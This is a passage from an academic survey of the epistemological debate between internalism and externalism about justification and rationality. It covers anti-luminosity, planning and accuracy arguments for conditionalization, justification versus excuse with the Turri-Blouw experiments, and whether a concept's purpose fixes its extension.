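Srinivasan assumes that Williamson is right and asks what follows. She calls a condition transparent if you are always in a position to know whether you are in it, and a norm lucid if anyone competent who knows the norm is always in a position to know which of their options conform to it. If there are no transparent conditions, there are no lucid norms.

Internalists object that people cannot always tell whether a reliable process produced their beliefs. But people also cannot always tell whether a belief is probable on their evidence, so the objection applies to internalist norms too. It does not help to distinguish, as some moral philosophers do, between the standard that makes an act right and the procedure people should use to decide what to do, because people will sometimes be unable to tell what the procedure requires as well.

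Introspection is still useful. Srinivasan compares knowing your own mind with knowing where you parked your car, which you usually do. On this comparison, internal and external conditions differ at most in how reliably we can detect them. Schwitzgebel, whose work she cites, thinks even this difference favours the outside world, because people are worse at judging their own imagery and emotions than the objects around them.

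Srinivasan also doubts that guidance, in the everyday sense, requires lucid norms. People preparing a Passover meal can follow the norm of setting one more place than there will be guests, even though a guest may not turn up or an extra one may arrive. Internalists can use this example to show that their norms still guide people, but externalists can use it just as well, so guidance no longer gives us a reason to favor mental conditions. Srinivasan thinks the lack of lucid norms is a bigger problem for internalists who want norms that nobody can violate blamelessly.

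She argues against access internalism. Mentalists, who hold only that rationality depends on mental states, can reject the demand for transparency, but then they need another reason to care about mental states in particular.

### Planning and causation without luminosity

Schafer thinks his argument from planning survives, partly because telling two situations apart, in his sense, requires only that you do something different in each, not that you know which one you are in.

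Schafer needs this weak sense of telling situations apart more than he suggests. On his internalism, the same beliefs are rational in situations that people can never tell apart. If telling two moments of the morning apart required knowing which of them it was, the woman could never tell any moment from the next. So if it were rational at dawn for her to believe that she feels cold, it would be rational a millisecond later, and so on until noon. In the weak sense, she can tell some moments apart because her confidence drops slightly from one to another, even though she does not notice. Her belief can then be rational at one moment and not at another. But the weak sense does not require any awareness of the difference. Nour's belief depends on whether her host is racist, although she has no idea how. A plan to believe that hosts are racist only when they are would therefore pass Schafer's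 test, and many internalists would not want it to.

Schafer's other reason is that the clause "other things being equal" in his rules already allows for conditions people cannot always detect. If Williamson is right, every plan needs this clause, and Schafer sees adding it as a kind of humility. His internalism then no longer gives the mind any special status.

Arguments from causation can more easily avoid assuming luminosity, since an experience can cause a belief whether or not the believer is in a position to know that she has it. But Schoenfield uses her causal argument only to give internalist plans a role in planning.

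McAllister uses a similar idea to argue for internalism about justification itself. He starts from the idea, which he finds in Descartes and Locke, that people can guarantee that their beliefs are justified by forming them carefully enough, even in a demon's world. Externalism does not allow this, because no amount of care would make a brain in a vat reliable. Internalists used to allow it by assuming that careful people can always know what their mental states are and what those states support. McAllister replaces this assumption with an account of dispositions.

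McAllister adapts an example from Pollock about learning to drive. An experienced driver brakes when she sees brake lights. She is following what she learned, because the appearance of the lights is her reason for braking as well as the cause. She does this without consulting a rule or forming a belief about her own experience. In the same way, an experience can be a person's reason for a belief even if she doesn't reflect on the experience. McAllister argues that if she has the right dispositions, they will lead her to justified beliefs in every possible world in which she has them.

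This removes the need for knowledge, but McAllister's guarantee still requires that a person be disposed to form a belief when and only when a certain state obtains. According to Srinivasan, people sometimes fail to know that they feel cold because their dispositions to believe are not perfectly fine-grained. So you may still be disposed to believe that you feel cold just after you have stopped feeling cold. McAllister could reply that the norm should refer to whatever state triggers the belief. But if the norms always fit the triggers, the guarantee is too easy to obtain, since even a rash person's beliefs respond to something in her mind.

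### Some norm for every situation

The most recent reply to Srinivasan, Bradley's (2026) *Internalism without cartesianism privilege*, tries to save even the internalism that requires access. Bradley grants that no norm about a particular mental condition can guide people in every situation, but argues that in every situation some such norm can. These claims are compatible because different norms can guide people in different situations.

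Suppose the norm is to dance if you are cold, and you are so close to the borderline that you are not in a position to know that you are cold. The norm cannot guide you in this case, but you can still know that you are not hot, so you can follow a weaker norm that permits you to dance if you are not hot. When you are freezing, you can follow the original norm.

Bradley combines such norms into an "Uber-norm", a very long list with an entry for every total body of evidence that a person could know by reflection. One entry might specify what to do if all the evidence you know you have is that you feel cold. You might not know which entry applies, because you can know that you feel cold without knowing that this is all you know. Bradley replies that you need only know that you feel cold. Speakers follow rules of grammar they cannot state, and Huckleberry Finn responds to the right moral considerations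 when he protects a runaway slave, even though he thinks he is doing wrong. Similarly, someone might be able to say only that a pointer is between 52 and 54, but reach directly for 53.

The same move helps Bradley answer an older objection from Wedgwood. If access to your reasons helps make your belief rational, then that access is itself one of the facts on which rationality depends. You would then seem to need access to that access, and so on for ever. Bradley answers that rationality can depend on a fact about what you have access to even if you don't have access to that fact.

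However, an externalist can write a list of the same kind. One entry could specify what to believe if the total evidence you know is that there is a hand in front of you, and another what to believe if it is only that there seems to be one. You and the demon victim would fall under different entries. Each of you would know the evidence that your entry mentions, and by Bradley's argument neither of you has to know which entry applies. He restricts his list to internal states, suggesting that states can guide us if they are well enough integrated with the rest of the mind, including the systems that control movement. But seeing a cup also controls how people reach for it, so an externalist will say that some factive states are integrated in this way too.

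### Evidence that does not reveal itself

The externalist's list has two entries that call for different degrees of confidence, and we can calculate how accurate they would make someone. Suppose a woman is about to open her eyes. In the good case she will see a hand in front of her, and in the bad case a demon will make it look as if there is one. She is 90% confident that she is in the good case. On the externalist view of evidence, she learns in the good case that there is a hand, which rules out the bad case. In the bad case she learns only that there seems to be a hand. She expected there to seem to be a hand in both cases, so this rules out neither.

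The following table compares three plans by squared distance from the truth, as with the clock, but counts only her confidence in the good case. Lower scores are better.

| Plan | Her confidence if the case is good | Her confidence if the case is bad | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 0.9 whatever happens | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 |
| Update on her evidence | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081 |
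| Be certain of the truth in each case | 1 | 0 | 0 |

She would always be right if she carried out the last plan. But to do so in the bad case, she would have to become certain that a demon was deceiving her, and she has learned nothing that indicates this. If she adopts the plan, she will probably think she sees a hand in both cases and be certain each time that she is in the good case. Her expected error would then be 0.1, higher than if she had kept her original confidence.

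Accuracy is the basis of a well-known argument for conditionalization, the standard rule for changing degrees of confidence. Under this rule, after you learn something, your confidence in any claim should equal your earlier confidence in that claim on the supposition that what you learned is true. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that, of all the plans for responding to what you learn, the plan to conditionalize has the greatest expected accuracy. Their proof covers only transparent evidence, meaning evidence that you are certain in advance you will learn if and only if it is true. In the example, the woman's evidence in the bad case, that there seems to be a hand, is not transparent, because it is also true in the good case, where she learns something stronger.

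Schoenfield showed in 2017 that without this restriction, the most accurate plan when you learn something is to conditionalize on the fact that you learned it, instead of on what you learned, as Zendejas Medina explains in *Just as Planned* (2023). This is the last plan in the table. In the bad case, the woman would conditionalize on the claim that the most she has learned is that there seems to be a hand. That claim is true only in the bad case, so she would become certain that she was in it. Matthias Hild had reached a similar result in 1998 for plans that protect people from accepting sets of bets that are guaranteed to lose them money.

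These results seem to create a dilemma for externalists who think people can rationally be uncertain what their evidence is. If all evidence is transparent, people who conditionalize are always certain what their evidence is. If some is not, the best plan is to conditionalize on the fact that they have the evidence they do. People become certain of whatever they conditionalize on, so those who follow this plan are also always certain what their evidence is. Either way, it would be irrational to be uncertain what one's evidence is.

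### Two ways of carrying out a plan

Zendejas Medina replies that having the best plan for a case does not commit you to carrying it out whenever you are in that case. Suppose a poker player decides before the next card that the best plan is to raise if she has the best hand. The card gives her the best hand, but from what she can see of the table, she appears to be losing. She is not irrational if she doesn't raise, because she has not learned that she has the best hand, which is the condition of her plan.

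He therefore distinguishes two principles about what rational people do after learning something:

- They carry out the plan that was best for the case in which they *learn* it.
- They carry out the plan that was best for the case in which it is *true*.

The two principles agree when evidence is transparent. Zendejas Medina thinks Hild and Schoenfield took the first for granted, and he defends the second. In the bad case, the woman has learned that there seems to be a hand, but not that this is all she has learned. Like the poker player, she does not have to carry out a plan whose condition she has not learned.

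For the bad case, the question is now how confident she should plan to be in the good case if there seems to be a hand, which is true in both cases. If she plans to have no confidence in the good case, she will be badly wrong nine times in ten, with an expected error of 0.9. Complete confidence has an expected error of 0.1, and 90% confidence has the lowest, 0.09. The best plan for the case in which there is a hand is still to be certain of it. Ordinary conditionalization recommends both of these degrees of confidence.

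Zendejas Medina derives his principle from two others. The first is that learning something does not change your preferences among plans for the case in which it is true. The second is that if your evidence implies that a plan's condition holds, you carry out the plan you prefer for that condition. He illustrates the first with someone who decided that a raincoat was best to take if it rained, then took an umbrella because she learned that it was raining. It would be odd for her to say that learning this had changed her mind about what to take if it rained. You may have good reason to change a plan if you learn more than that its condition holds. Someone who plans to sell a lottery ticket if offered $100 should reconsider if she receives the offer and also learns that the ticket has won.

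A similar argument works for bets, without assuming that belief aims at accuracy. Before opening her eyes, the woman values a ticket that pays $1 in the good case at 90 cents, and she would value it the same on the supposition that there seems to be a hand. If her confidence in the good case fell to zero when she learned only that there seems to be a hand, she would be willing to give the ticket away. This would go against her own earlier preference for what to do in that situation.

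Zendejas Medina argues that an externalist can consistently excuse people from plans because of what they have not learned, since plans differ from principles of rationality. A principle can apply to you without your knowing that it does, but a plan is your own commitment, and it requires nothing further of you until you learn that its condition holds. If you want gin and the glass in front of you happens to contain gin, leaving it alone is irrational only if you know what is in it, though you do not also have to know that you know.

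He admits that he has no argument against someone who doubts that people ever have to stick to their earlier plans. He also concludes only that externalism about evidence is compatible with the arguments for conditionalization, and does not try to show that the woman really has different evidence in the two cases. An internalist who thinks her evidence is the same in both can accept his account of plans and tell her to remain 90% confident whatever happens.

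The account also gives her little help when she opens her eyes. She should be certain in the good case and 90% confident in the bad one, but in the bad case she cannot tell which applies. If she could tell that her confidence was 90%, and knew the rule, she could infer that she was in the bad case. The account therefore works only if people can be uncertain of their own degrees of confidence as well as of their evidence. Zendejas Medina accepts that they can be, and says externalists typically deny that norms must always provide this kind of guidance. He is describing ideally rational people, who may lack information but make no mistakes in applying the rule.

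### Which failures of guidance matter

Since no norm guides people perfectly, internalists need a reason to think that some failures matter more than others. Someone who plans to wear a coat while she feels cold will go wrong only around the moment the feeling stops, and it will hardly matter if she takes the coat off slightly too late. But someone who plans to distrust her senses whenever a demon is undetectably deceiving her will fail every time. An internalist could therefore say that people must be able to conform to a norm of rationality in nearly all the cases it covers, with exceptions only in borderline ones. This requirement favours internal conditions without assuming that any of them are luminous.

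It needs two kinds of support. The first is evidence that people's failures to respond to internal conditions are mostly borderline. Schwitzgebel's findings seem to count against this, but they concern people's judgements about their experiences. The arguments from planning and causation require only that people's beliefs about the world depend on their experiences, which could be true even when people describe those experiences badly. Psychologists could test this by finding cases in which people misdescribe an experience and checking whether their other beliefs follow the experience or the description.

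The internalist also needs a reason to think that the purpose of judging beliefs rational requires guidance in the demon's world as well as in ordinary life. An externalist can say that a norm need only guide people well in their usual surroundings, and experiments cannot refute her. An internalist would have to identify something people use judgements of rationality for, and show that the judgements could not serve that use if they differed between ordinary life and the demon's world.

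If the purpose is to help the woman plan for accurate beliefs, the answer depends on how she will respond. If her confidence would actually be 1 in the good case and 0.9 in the bad, she does better to update on the externalist's evidence, with an expected error of 0.081. If she will be equally confident in both cases, as Schafer and Schoenfield would expect, she can do no better than an expected error of 0.09, which she gets by planning to remain 90% confident in either case.

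## One notion or several: rationality, knowledge and excuses

Schafer asks how people should plan what to believe, while Craig asks how they pick out good informants. A concept that suits one of these purposes may not suit the other, so internalists and externalists might each be right about a different concept, and several philosophers have proposed versions of this view. Williamson and others offer externalists a different response, that the demon victim has an excuse for his beliefs but no justification.

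### Two jobs, two concepts

Schafer gives judgements of knowledge and judgements of rationality different roles. When we judge that someone knows something, we treat her as a person to rely on, so we care whether she is in fact well connected to the truth. When we judge that her belief is rational, we care only about differences she could respond to. The demon victim can therefore be rational while knowing nothing about his surroundings. Schafer claims that people need the second kind of judgement, whatever they call it. He allows that the word "rational" also has an externalist use, and suspects that its meaning varies with context.

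Richard Foley had also separated the theory of rationality from the theory of knowledge in the 1980s. Sylvan explains in *Respect for Truth and the Normativity of Epistemic Rationality* that Foley left the question of what standing a belief needs to be knowledge to the theory of knowledge. The theory of rationality has a more personal purpose. Roughly, Foley holds that a belief is rational if the believer would, on careful reflection, regard it as a good way of pursuing the truth by her own deepest standards.

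In 1988 Goldman distinguished strong from weak justification. A belief is strongly justified if a reliable method produced it, so we can use this notion to assess whether people's methods lead them to the truth. A belief is weakly justified if the method is unreliable but the believer is not to blame for using it, because she doesn't think it unreliable and has no reliable way of finding out that it is. The demon victim has weakly justified beliefs, and so may someone who grows up in an isolated society where everyone consults oracles.

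Weak justification depends partly on the believer's surroundings, even though it sounds internalist. Suppose two villagers consult the same oracle for the same reasons, but one of them has an unopened chest in her attic containing a record of the oracle's failures. She has a reliable way of finding out that the oracle is useless, and her neighbour doesn't. The two may be alike in every internal respect, yet only the neighbour's belief is weakly justified.

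Sosa draws a different distinction, between animal and reflective knowledge. Someone has animal knowledge if her belief is true because of her competence, as an archer's shot may hit the target because of her skill. Reflective knowledge also requires a competent grasp of why the belief is trustworthy. Norman the clairvoyant may have animal knowledge of where the President is, but he lacks reflective knowledge because he has no view about his own power. This would explain why people are unsure what to say about him. The demon victim has neither kind of knowledge, because his beliefs are false. Sosa can credit him only with the competence itself, which would serve him well in normal conditions.

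A pluralist also has to show that two jobs require two concepts, since one concept might do both, as a kitchen knife can both chop and spread. The best reason to think they do is that the jobs have incompatible requirements. Choosing informants requires a concept that applies to us and not to the demon victim, while planning what to believe, if Schafer is right, requires one that doesn't separate us from the victim. But this reason depends on Schafer's argument, and an externalist who accepts only his weak constraint on planning can deny that we need the second concept.

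### Being justified and being able to justify

Goldman later defended reliability as a complete account of justification, rather than settling for two notions. Cormick (2019), in *El problema de la racionalidad y el debate entre internismo y externismo*, describes his 2016 exchange with Michael Williams on this point and contrasts his hard line with the views of BonJour and Jennifer Lackey. BonJour came to think that "knowledge" has more than one meaning, and that which one matters depends on context. Lackey holds that justification has two components, reliability and rationality. If a belief needs both to be justified, neither Norman's beliefs nor the demon victim's are justified.

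Williams agreed with Goldman that facts outside the mind can help to justify beliefs. But he argued that people are accountable for what they believe, just as they are for what they do. On his view, someone with a justified belief is entitled to use it in her reasoning and to pass it on to others. She has this entitlement by default, without first having to produce an argument, until somebody raises a reasonable challenge. The challenger needs grounds too.

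Goldman replied that Williams had changed the subject. Being justified, he argued, is a state, while justifying a belief is something people do, and someone who is bad at arguing may still be justified in believing what she sees. He also returned to his point about forgotten evidence. Sally once read in the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for her, and Goldman thought her belief was still justified even though she no longer remembers where she learned it.

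Cormick objects that Goldman isn't entitled to assume this, because Goldman set out to criticise internalism on its own terms. If justification is a matter of doing one's duty, it isn't obvious that Sally remains justified once someone has given her a good reason for doubt and she has no answer. Cormick adds that people rarely challenge one another's reports of colours but constantly ask for reasons for claims about climate change or spending on education. A theory that starts from people's practices should account for this practice of asking for reasons.

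That seems right, and it supports having at least two notions, which is all Cormick wants. It doesn't show that Sally's belief was unjustified in every sense, or that a notion based on accountability must be internalist. If someone challenged the demon victim about his cup, he would say that he could see it in good light. This would satisfy another victim of the same demon but not us. To judge whether his answer is good enough, we would have to decide whose information counts, a problem that Greco and Hedden's principle about deference also left open.

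### Whether the remaining dispute is about words

Most internalists and externalists agree that the demon victim responds sensibly to how things seem and that his senses are unreliable. If one of them then says "justified" and the other "not justified", they may not really disagree. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers describes a dispute as verbal, intuitively, when the parties agree about the relevant facts and disagree only about how to describe them. In an example he takes from William James, a man runs round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people argue about whether the man has gone round the squirrel. One test Chalmers recommends is to stop using the disputed word and see whether any disagreement is left.

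Without the words "justified" and "rational", people can still disagree about quite a lot, including whether the judgements they use in planning must treat indistinguishable situations alike. They can also disagree about knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, internalists about knowledge think that knowing something requires meeting some condition that depends wholly on the knower's own perspective, and externalists deny this. In *Verbal Debates in Epistemology*, Daniel Greco (2015) likewise argues that most debates in epistemology are immune to the charge of being merely verbal, though he allows that the charge may have some limited success.

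One part of the dispute seems to disappear. Moderate internalists say only that internalist norms have some important role, perhaps in planning or in allocating blame. An externalist about justification can agree, as Goldman could have in 1988. But BonJour and Cohen wanted to establish a much stronger view with their cases, that justification itself depends only on internal conditions.

Sylvan thinks that internalists should not settle for the weaker claim, although he accepts the distinction behind it. In an example he adapts from Bernard Williams, Bernie has a glass that appears to contain gin and tonic but is in fact full of petrol. The petrol is a conclusive reason not to drink, yet it is not irrational for Bernie to plan to take a sip. Because of cases like this, philosophers of action often distinguish acting rationally from responding correctly to all the reasons there are.

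Sylvan draws the same distinction for belief. Justified beliefs respond to genuine reasons, which can include facts outside the mind, whereas rational beliefs respond competently to what appear to be reasons. In *On the Normativity of Epistemic Rationality*, Sylvan (2014) observes that philosophers have usually treated reasons-based accounts of justification as the model of internalism, but he argues that they should expect such accounts to be strongly externalist.

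Internalists then have to explain why rationality matters. When we call someone irrational, we seem to be advising her as well as assessing her. But rationality can require people to give up reliable methods and keep unreliable ones, so someone who wants the truth may wonder why she should care about being rational. Sylvan says that internalists would win only a "Pyrrhic victory" if rationality turned out to matter for praise and criticism but not for what people ought to believe. His own answer is that rational belief is valuable as a way of respecting the truth, and that this value doesn't come from leading to the truth. Similarly, choosing a present carefully can honour a friend even if the parcel gets lost.

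A simpler answer is also available, and it doesn't need a new kind of value. People seldom have to choose knowingly between a rational belief and a reliably formed one. Norman could rationally trust his hunches once he learned how reliable they were, and the demon victim could no longer rationally trust his senses once he learned about the demon. So someone trying to form beliefs reliably will usually do the same things as someone trying to form them rationally. The difference between the two standards matters mainly to an onlooker who knows more than the believer, and she can say that the demon victim is both rational and unreliable.

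### Excuses in law and in belief

Other externalists don't want to accept an internalist kind of justification alongside their own. They borrow the distinction between justifications and excuses from law and ethics. Someone who hits an attacker to save her own life has a justification, because she does nothing wrong. If robbers threaten to kill a man unless he drives their getaway car, he does something wrong by driving it, but the threat excuses him. Williamson holds that people should believe only what they know, and that a belief which falls short of knowledge is at best excusable. Littlejohn, in *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses*, thinks that understanding the distinction better would change how philosophers interpret the intuitions behind the dispute. On this view, our sympathy for the demon victim is a sign that his beliefs are excusable, not that they are justified.

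Mikkel Gerken has complained that this response is ad hoc. *Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction* discusses his complaint and adds another, that it isn't enough to say the demon victim is excused. Someone who forms wild beliefs because a kidnapper has drugged her is also blameless, but the demon victim seems to be doing something well that the drugged person is doing badly.

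Williamson answers that any norm brings two others with it. If you should believe only what you know, then you should also be disposed to do so, and you should do what someone with that disposition would do in your situation. The demon victim breaks the first norm but keeps the other two, since a person disposed to believe only what she knows would trust her senses in his place. The drugged woman does not do what such a person would do.

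This is a good answer, but it brings Williamson closer to his opponents. He now has a standard by which the demon victim does as well as we do, and internalists may reply that this is what they meant by rationality. They still disagree about what explains the standard. Williamson derives it from the norm of knowledge, while an internalist like Foley thinks we can understand it without mentioning knowledge. *On justifications and excuses* (2018) rejects any appeal to excuses as a reply to the demon case. Externalists such as Simion don't need one, because they think the victim's beliefs are justified.

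Daniel Greco asks what the distinction between justifications and excuses is for. In *Justifications and Excuses in Epistemology* (2019), he points out that introductory criminal law textbooks cover it as a standard topic, but epistemologists have paid little attention to how excused beliefs differ from justified ones. According to a University of Michigan announcement of a talk by Greco, he looks closely at the distinction's roles in law and argues that no similar distinction has comparable roles in epistemology. He concludes that philosophers cannot assume the distinction applies to belief just because ethics and epistemology are both about what people ought to do or think.

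One role of the distinction between justification and excuse in law is to guide people. According to a textbook discussion, *Justification versus Excuse*, people should take justifiable paths instead of wrongful but excusable ones, so the law has to label the paths clearly. Applied to belief, this reasoning suggests that the externalist's label is wrong. Calling the demon victim merely excused would imply that people in his position should take some other path, but they could find no better one. Schoenfield's argument about blame makes much the same point.

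Lawyers also use the distinction to decide what third parties may do. On a common view, you may help someone whose act is justified and resist someone whose act is merely excused. Suppose a shopkeeper is about to shoot a boy who is pointing a toy gun at him. A bystander who can see that the gun is a toy may try to stop the shopkeeper, which is a reason to say that the shopkeeper has only an excuse. Likewise, someone who knows about the demon should not adopt the victim's beliefs and may try to correct them. This is the most promising parallel for the externalist, but we can already describe the difference by saying that the victim doesn't know what he thinks he knows. The parallel therefore gives us no reason to call his beliefs "unjustified but excused" rather than "rational but mistaken".

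The demon victim resembles the shopkeeper, since each relies on a reasonable but mistaken belief. Even if the parallel were perfect, the law would not settle whether the victim is justified or only excused. Baron reports in *Justifications and excuses* that moral and legal philosophers disagree about which is true of such people. They disagree partly because they differ over whether justification is mainly about agents or about acts. Epistemologists face a similar choice between assessing the believer and assessing the belief.

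If Greco is right, an externalist can still define "justified" so that the demon victim's beliefs are not justified, but she can't defend this definition by saying that internalists have overlooked a familiar distinction. She has to explain what people would lose if they said only whether the victim is rational, reliable or knowledgeable. Williamson could say that they would lose sight of what belief is supposed to achieve, but that claim comes from his theory of belief, not from the law.

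### Drivers with faulty speedometers

Some experimental evidence suggests that people do confuse blameless wrongdoing with doing nothing wrong. Turri and Blouw, in *Excuse Validation* (2015), gave volunteers stories about characters who break a rule because of misleading evidence. In one, Doreen is driving home from the mechanic's on a road with a limit of 55 miles per hour. Her speedometer reads 55, but it is faulty and she is doing 60. Other stories were about baking, farming, making an assertion and playing in a chess tournament.

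In the first experiment, Turri and Blouw excluded participants who failed comprehension questions about the story. The rest had acknowledged, for example, that the speed limit was 55 and that Doreen was doing 60. Of these, 92% said that the character should not be criticised, but only about half agreed that the action was in any sense incorrect, ranging from 41% for the chess player to 56% for the baker.

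The second experiment dropped the other questions and simply asked whether the character had broken the rules. The third used short versions of the chess story that left out the details of the excuse:

| Experiment | Participants | Story | Said the act was incorrect or broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 153 | Detailed excuse | About 50% |
| 2 | 150 | Detailed excuse | 56% |
| 3 | 95 | No detailed excuse | 98% |

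In the second experiment, people who denied that the character had broken a rule were about as confident as those who said the character had. The third experiment shows that people who deny this are not just reluctant to accuse others of breaking rules. In one version, the player "was tricked into believing" that he had longer to move, and nearly everyone still said that he broke the rules. People seem to need the details of the trick before they deny that he did.

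In *Excuse Validation: A Cross-cultural Study*, Turri found the same pattern among 329 Koreans and Americans, with older people more likely to deny that anyone had broken a rule. He also reports that when the same people answered both questions in the earlier experiments, the most common combination of answers was that the character did not break the rules but did unintentionally break them, which is a contradiction. Turri and Blouw's explanation is that "no" means something like "I'm not going to blame her", while "unintentionally" lets people report the breach without blaming anyone. Turri thinks this is incomplete, because perhaps a quarter of people deny even the unintentional breach. He suggests that some people have absorbed the idea that rule-breakers deserve punishment so thoroughly that they cannot admit a blameless person has broken a rule.

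Turri and Blouw conclude that a counterexample to a proposed rule is suspect if it describes someone who reasonably thinks he is following the rule but isn't, because of something outside his awareness or control. The demon victim fits this description if the rule is to form beliefs reliably, and philosophers usually describe his deception in detail. So an externalist can say that people call the victim's beliefs justified because they don't want to blame him. Turri and Blouw add, however, that a suspect counterexample may still be genuine.

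These experiments help the externalist only by giving us a reason to put less weight on the verdict that the demon victim has done nothing wrong. They don't support the opposite verdict. We know that half the participants were wrong about Doreen because the story gives both the speed limit and her speed. We have no similar way to know that the demon victim has broken a rule, because philosophers disagree about whether there is a rule requiring reliability. If the rule is to follow your evidence, and his evidence is how things seem to him, he has kept it.

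They also barely affect the verdict about rationality. To check people's understanding, Turri and Blouw asked, among other things, whether it was reasonable for Doreen to think that she was driving at 55, and they counted "yes" as the right answer. They assumed that someone who relies on a faulty instrument through no fault of her own can have a reasonable belief. A reliabilist could agree, because trusting a speedometer is usually a reliable method, so the question doesn't favour internalism. But it does show that people can separate a reasonable belief from a breach of the rules, which is how pluralists describe the demon victim.

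An experiment on the demon case itself would be more useful. If people call the victim justified only to avoid blaming him, many should change their minds when they can say instead that his beliefs are "unjustified through no fault of his own". If they still call him justified, or say that his beliefs are unjustified but rational, the externalist will need another explanation. She already needs one for Norman. He uses a reliable method and people still criticise him, so a tendency to excuse people who break rules cannot explain their judgement.

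## Whether a concept's purpose settles what it applies to

So far, internalists and externalists have mostly disagreed about what judgements of rationality are for and which standards would suit that purpose. A critic can grant both points and object to what comes next. Functional arguments end with a conclusion about which beliefs are rational, and to reach it they need an assumption along these lines:

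**Purpose fixes extension:** a concept correctly applies in just those cases where applying it serves its purpose.

The assumption has some appeal. People use the word "ripe" to decide when to pick fruit, and it would be surprising if the word correctly applied to plums that nobody should pick yet. But the assumption is a substantial claim about how words get their meanings. Dogramaci defends it in *Forget and Forgive* (2015) and uses it to solve a problem about memory.

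### Joe's belief about coffee

Joe, a coffee addict, once convinced himself that coffee is good for his health, purely because he wanted it to be. He knew at the time that this was wishful thinking. He still believes it but has forgotten how he came to. Is the belief still irrational?

Joe has never had any evidence that coffee is healthy, so it seems odd that he could make his belief rational by forgetting something, as if he were laundering money. Some philosophers suggest that he now has a reason for the belief, because he thinks that most of his beliefs have stood the test of time. Dogramaci answers that anything Joe could cite to support this general belief would make his reasoning circular. The general belief may be justified by default, but then Joe still has no positive reason to believe that coffee is healthy.

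If the belief is still irrational, Joe is stuck being irrational, because he has no evidence against the belief and so no reason to give it up. New evidence might not fully correct it either. Someone who starts out irrationally confident that a coin is biased will become less confident as she sees heads and tails come up equally often, but she will remain more confident than she would have been with a sensible starting point. Joe's confidence that coffee is healthy will carry over in the same way. He may even distrust people who tell him about his wishful thinking, because he thinks coffee is healthy, and a careful thinker is more likely than a wishful one to have discovered this. Nearly everyone is in Joe's position about something, since people keep most of their beliefs long after they have forgotten the grounds for them.

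Philosophers disagree about whether beliefs like Joe's are rational, and the disagreement doesn't follow the split between internalists and externalists. Goldman, an externalist, and Michael Huemer, an internalist, both call such beliefs irrational. Conee and Feldman, also internalists, call them rational. Many on each side simply report an intuition, so Dogramaci argues instead from the purpose of the concept of rationality.

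He assumes less here than epistemic communism does. He says only that people criticise beliefs in order to make unreliable people form beliefs more reliably, which makes testimony safer to accept. He also assumes that words like "irrational" earn their keep by doing something that "unreliable" cannot do just as well. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If Joe doesn't know where his belief came from, calling it irrational won't make him more reliable, because he can't connect the criticism with any habit of wishful thinking.
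2. If someone tells him where it came from, he learns that it is unreliable, and calling it irrational adds nothing. If he accepts the news and keeps the belief anyway, people can criticise him, but for a new fault.
3. Calling it irrational won't improve other people's habits either. Those who don't know about Joe's past are no better placed than he is. With those who do know, it is more effective to criticise his original wishful thinking.
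4. So criticising his present belief does not serve the purpose of criticism.
5. When criticism would improve nothing, we best serve its purpose by treating the belief as permissible.
6. So it serves the purpose to call Joe's belief rational, and therefore it is rational.

The fifth step is weaker than those before it. If criticising Joe is pointless, we gain nothing by calling him irrational, but it doesn't follow that we gain anything by calling him rational, since we could just say nothing. Dogramaci assumes that every belief is either irrational or permissible, and that we should choose "permissible" if we have to evaluate Joe's belief. But these assumptions give us little reason to think that people adopted the word "rational" to cover beliefs like Joe's.

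Dogramaci also tries to explain why his verdict feels wrong. Even if coffee is healthy, Joe doesn't know that it is, and we can say so to warn others not to rely on him. We can also criticise him for having forgotten his wishful thinking. Dogramaci thinks people easily mistake these complaints for the complaint that Joe's present belief is irrational.

Goldman thinks that Sally's belief about broccoli is still justified by an article she has forgotten, and that Joe's belief is still unjustified because of how it began. Dogramaci calls both beliefs rational, since criticising either would be pointless. If Dogramaci is right, reliabilists who count a belief's history are mistaken. But an externalist can stop counting history without becoming an internalist. She might say that keeping a belief you have no reason to doubt is a reliable habit among people whose beliefs mostly start out true. Among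 compulsive wishful thinkers, the same habit would mostly preserve errors, so whether it justifies keeping a belief still depends on external facts.

### From a useful word to a correct one

Suppose it is useful to call Joe's belief rational. Dogramaci concludes from this that the belief is rational, and he acknowledges that his argument is neither deductively valid nor an ordinary inductive inference. The controversial step is from the usefulness of applying a word to the correctness of applying it. The next step is harmless, because once we know that a word correctly applies to something, we can use the word ourselves. For example, if "knows" applies only to truths, then Alice knows no lies.

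His defence appeals to simplicity. People could have had a word with a slightly different meaning, one that correctly applied to Joe's belief even though calling the belief irrational did no good. It is simpler, and so more plausible, to suppose that people adopted a word that is correct where it is useful. On this defence, a word's purpose is evidence of what it applies to, and other evidence could outweigh it.

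Dogramaci was more cautious in 2012, when he wrote that views about what a piece of language is for do not usually support conclusions about its meaning or the properties it describes. He mentioned only a few famous exceptions, including a much-debated argument that there is little more to truth than the usefulness of the word "true". The two papers are consistent if words like "irrational" are another exception. But the appeal to simplicity is not specific to epistemic words. If it works for "irrational", it should work for nearly any word with a clear use, and the exceptions would be numerous.

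### Useful falsehoods and blunt tools

Firearms instructors tell beginners to assume that every gun is loaded. People call guns "loaded" mostly to prevent accidents, and calling an empty gun loaded may well prevent one, but the gun is still empty. Philosophers who argue from purpose accept that there are useful falsehoods in epistemology too. Hannon and Woodard, in *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*, consider someone who doesn't care at all about the truth. Following Sharon Street, they say we might be justified in telling him he has a reason to follow the evidence even if this is strictly false, just as we might tell a nervous student she will do well in her exam.

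The best reply is that a falsehood's usefulness depends on what the word already means. Calling an empty gun loaded makes people careful only because they take "loaded" to mean that it contains ammunition. If everyone knew the gun was empty, calling it loaded would do no good. A defender can therefore restrict the assumption to cases where everyone involved knows the relevant facts.

A concept can also serve its purpose well overall but fail to serve it in particular cases, so the purpose can explain why we have the concept without settling each application of it. The law in many countries treats people as adults at eighteen because most of them can manage their own affairs by then, and because checking a birthday is easier than judging maturity. A sensible seventeen-year-old is not legally an adult, although treating her as one might serve the law's purpose.

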